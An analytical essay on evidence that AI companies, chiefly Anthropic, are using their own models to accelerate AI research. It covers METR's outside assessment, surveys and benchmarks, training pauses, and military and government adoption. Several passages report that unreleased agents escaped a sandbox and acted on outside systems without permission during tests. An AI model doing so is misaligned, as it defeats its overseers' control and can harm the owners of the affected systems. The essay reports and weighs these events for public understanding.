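Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. No hospital or law firm in the surveys has changed how it works as much in 15 months.

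The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, which measure quantity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, has modelled what the figure implies in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spends half her week writing code and half deciding what to build and checking it, and every change needs both. Even if AI writes the code instantly, she can make only twice as many changes. For an eightfold rise, coding would have had to fill seven-eighths of her week.

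If it didn't, the extra code must get less thought per line or be less valuable. Some of it is clearly work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but a company that had to pay for four years of labour would probably have left most of them undone.

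Staff estimates are no better as evidence. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its best model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that another staff survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report that February, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people answer such questions badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People are probably no better at judging their own speed now, though models have improved enormously since then.

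Anthropic's tests with a fixed goal are more convincing. The company asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

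Other companies' claims are harder to assess. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan and his colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google didn't define what counted as human intervention or release the code or logs. They still thought the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They asked for outsiders to check such claims.

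### An outside look at Anthropic

METR was able to do some of that checking. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

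METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

| Measure of speed-up at Anthropic | Factor | Who judged it |
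|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, 2026 against 2024 | 8 | Company count |
| Own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 | Staff |
| Own output with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | 12 | Staff |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | METR, from company data |
| The same, counting all developers' models | 1.4 | METR |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Both that figure and the 1.9 can be roughly right. If AI made about half of the work of improving a model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.9 times as fast. If AI later did the same for three-quarters of the work, the whole would go 3.2 times as fast. The unchanged work limits the overall speedup, as waiting for a court date does in a lawsuit, but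 the speedup could grow quickly if that share of the work shrank.

METR found no convincing evidence of obstacles that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, but said that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might be missing some. It doesn't think AI can yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. So Anthropic has not reached the recursive self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor said would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. But helping people double the pace of research is a much larger effect than most of the surveys in medicine or law have found.

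But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR counts every developer's models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress and so exaggerated the later jump. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that one could argue from released models alone that the trend hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This evidence all concerns well-specified tasks, which may be where AI helps most.

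The public can't check the work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could become a road map for others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is still better evidence than the company's own figures, because METR reached its own conclusions and had no financial reason to exaggerate.

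### Pauses and withheld models

In the summer of 2026 the companies met an obstacle that the AI Futures Project hadn't listed. During tests, their own agents acted on outside systems without permission. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two weeks later Anthropic had also halted some reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

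OpenAI also restricted its releases. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, and Axios reported that it would limit the strongest cyber features of the existing GPT-6 Astra to selected users. Hacking is a sensible place to start such restrictions, because attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. For that reason, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their own argument and expect AI's misuse to spread faster than its use in business.

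They don't conclude that governments should restrict releases. They think restrictions take useful tools away from everyone to stop a few criminals, and that hostile states can match the best models within months anyway. They would rather put the effort into making society harder to damage. If they are right about how quickly hostile states can catch up, OpenAI's limits give defenders some time to fix weaknesses but can't keep the capability scarce for long.

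On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay, but Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he will extend the delay if safety hasn't improved enough by January.

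Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but losing them would undo only a small part of Anthropic's recent gain in speed. Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks in a year, its pace would fall only from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.7. In practice, the company stopped much less than that. It finished training two unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express, the same months in which it paused some reinforcement learning and Amodei first called on the industry to slow down.

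Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about how much its caution slows it down, because the company sets its own training schedule and nobody outside can tell whether the next run would have started on time. The company's rules about when to be careful have a similar weakness, since a threshold slows a company only if it notices that it has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

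When a company cancels a model's public release, doctors and programmers elsewhere keep using the previous model, but the company's own engineers may still have the new one. METR believes that unreleased models were speeding up Anthropic's research. Unless a company also restricts its own use, cancelling a release slows diffusion and leaves the most aggressive adopters further ahead of everyone else.

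### Government

For government, the AI Futures Project relied mainly on the survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. That looks high beside Gallup's later finding that 52% of all American workers used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and only 15% used it daily. If both surveys are right, government employees in 2025 were about as likely to use AI at least several times a week as the whole workforce was to use it at all a year later. This is possible if the government survey reached mostly office staff. More likely, keen users answered it at a higher rate, which also inflates the surveys of doctors and lawyers.

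The survey also covers the wrong people for testing the project's claim, which is mostly about politicians and their staff. Most government employees teach, process claims or enforce rules they didn't write. The closest figure for people with real power is for federal judges, and it counts anyone who has used AI even once.

The project's main example of AI at the top of government is the set of tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. Each country's rate was about half of America's trade deficit in goods with that country, divided by America's imports from it, with a minimum of 10%. A country that sold Americans $200 billion of goods and bought $100 billion would face a tariff of 25%. Economists don't normally set tariffs this way. The project argued that the formula made no real sense, but that four of the most popular AI models recommended it when asked how to calculate a tariff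 policy.

The government denies that it used AI and, according to the project, refused to say who made the calculation or how. This is suspicious but not strong evidence, because a hurried official could have thought of such a simple formula unaided. If you start with a one-in-five chance that somebody used a chatbot, and assume that a chatbot would almost certainly suggest this formula while a person working alone would choose it one time in three, seeing the formula should raise your estimate to about 43%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought the formula absurd would get a higher answer, but the claim remains unproven.

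If officials did use a chatbot to set the tariffs, it would be a striking example of informal AI use in a high-stakes decision, with nobody checking the answer. But one case wouldn't show that officials in general hand such decisions to chatbots, and the anger over the tariffs might have made them warier of being caught.

The project also expects AI to influence regulation in its own favour as officials come to rely on it. American policy has favoured the industry. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and The Indian Express lists Trump among those who disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down. But Trump's promise to deregulate and his rivalry with China are enough to explain this policy without any influence from AI.

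### Armed forces

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The AI Futures Project pointed out that this didn't happen until late 2026 in its scenario, so the military was more than a year ahead of a forecast that many readers had thought too fast. The group said it didn't know the details of how the military used AI.

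The sum is small for the department, about a thousandth of its annual spending. A contract is also weak evidence of adoption, because the department could spend the money on trials that never lead to regular use, like many companies' AI projects.

In September 2026, Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok through a secure platform, about a year after the first contracts. Some hospitals took longer than that to replace one version of a sepsis alarm with the next. The Pentagon's leaders can give orders and have decided to move quickly, which makes it an exception to the argument that long meetings and slow procurement delay adoption in institutions.

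However, giving 3 million people access is deployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full. Outsiders do not know how many of the 3 million use the platform, how often, or for what. A clerk might use ChatGPT to tidy a leave form, while an analyst might ask it which building to strike, and a wrong answer to the analyst could kill people. A secure platform helps keep military information private, but it does not make the answers more likely to be right.

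Hospitals can wait for better evidence without losing much to their competitors, but armed forces have to consider that an enemy may not wait, and they can't find out how far ahead it is. Fear of a rival's progress could push cautious armies to copy bold ones even when nobody has shown that the technology works, so the most aggressive adopter would set the pace more completely than in any civilian field. That fear could also lead armies to trust systems too early, since they rarely get to test weapons under the conditions of a real war.

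### Did the fastest pull the others along?

Amodei accepts that his company helps to speed up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible and others copy them. He thinks this works better if that company is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi replies that the strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good behaviour, and that a company in second place could still set the good example.

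McCandlish's reason for the redactions supports the critic's first point. He expects rivals to go faster if they learn how Anthropic uses AI in its research, which implies that they would copy its methods. Secrecy should slow the copying, though rivals can still see the results and guess that something worked. In the Bass model, q is high among AI companies because they watch each other closely and move quickly, and secrecy is one of the few things that lowers it.

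Caution seems to spread among AI companies too, but the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's pause came two weeks after reports of OpenAI's, but both companies' agents had misbehaved, so each might have paused without the other. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Backing the call does not in itself delay anything. Amodei describes a more concrete mechanism. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

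Investors didn't punish the delay, at least at first. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, WPXI reports. One day's trading in a new stock proves little, and buyers may have been responding to something else. But a company that expects investors to tolerate a six-week precautionary delay has less reason to keep pace with its boldest competitor.

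The AI companies' record in 2026 therefore gives some support to both sides. They adopted their own technology faster than any profession and seem to have sped up their research by doing so. Their heavy use of agents also caused the failures that made them stop, which they did within weeks and without a regulator's order. Hospitals reacted much more slowly to the sepsis alarm, which hundreds of them kept running for years. An AI company whose agent breaks into someone else's computers made the software itself, so it can't blame a supplier as a hospital can.
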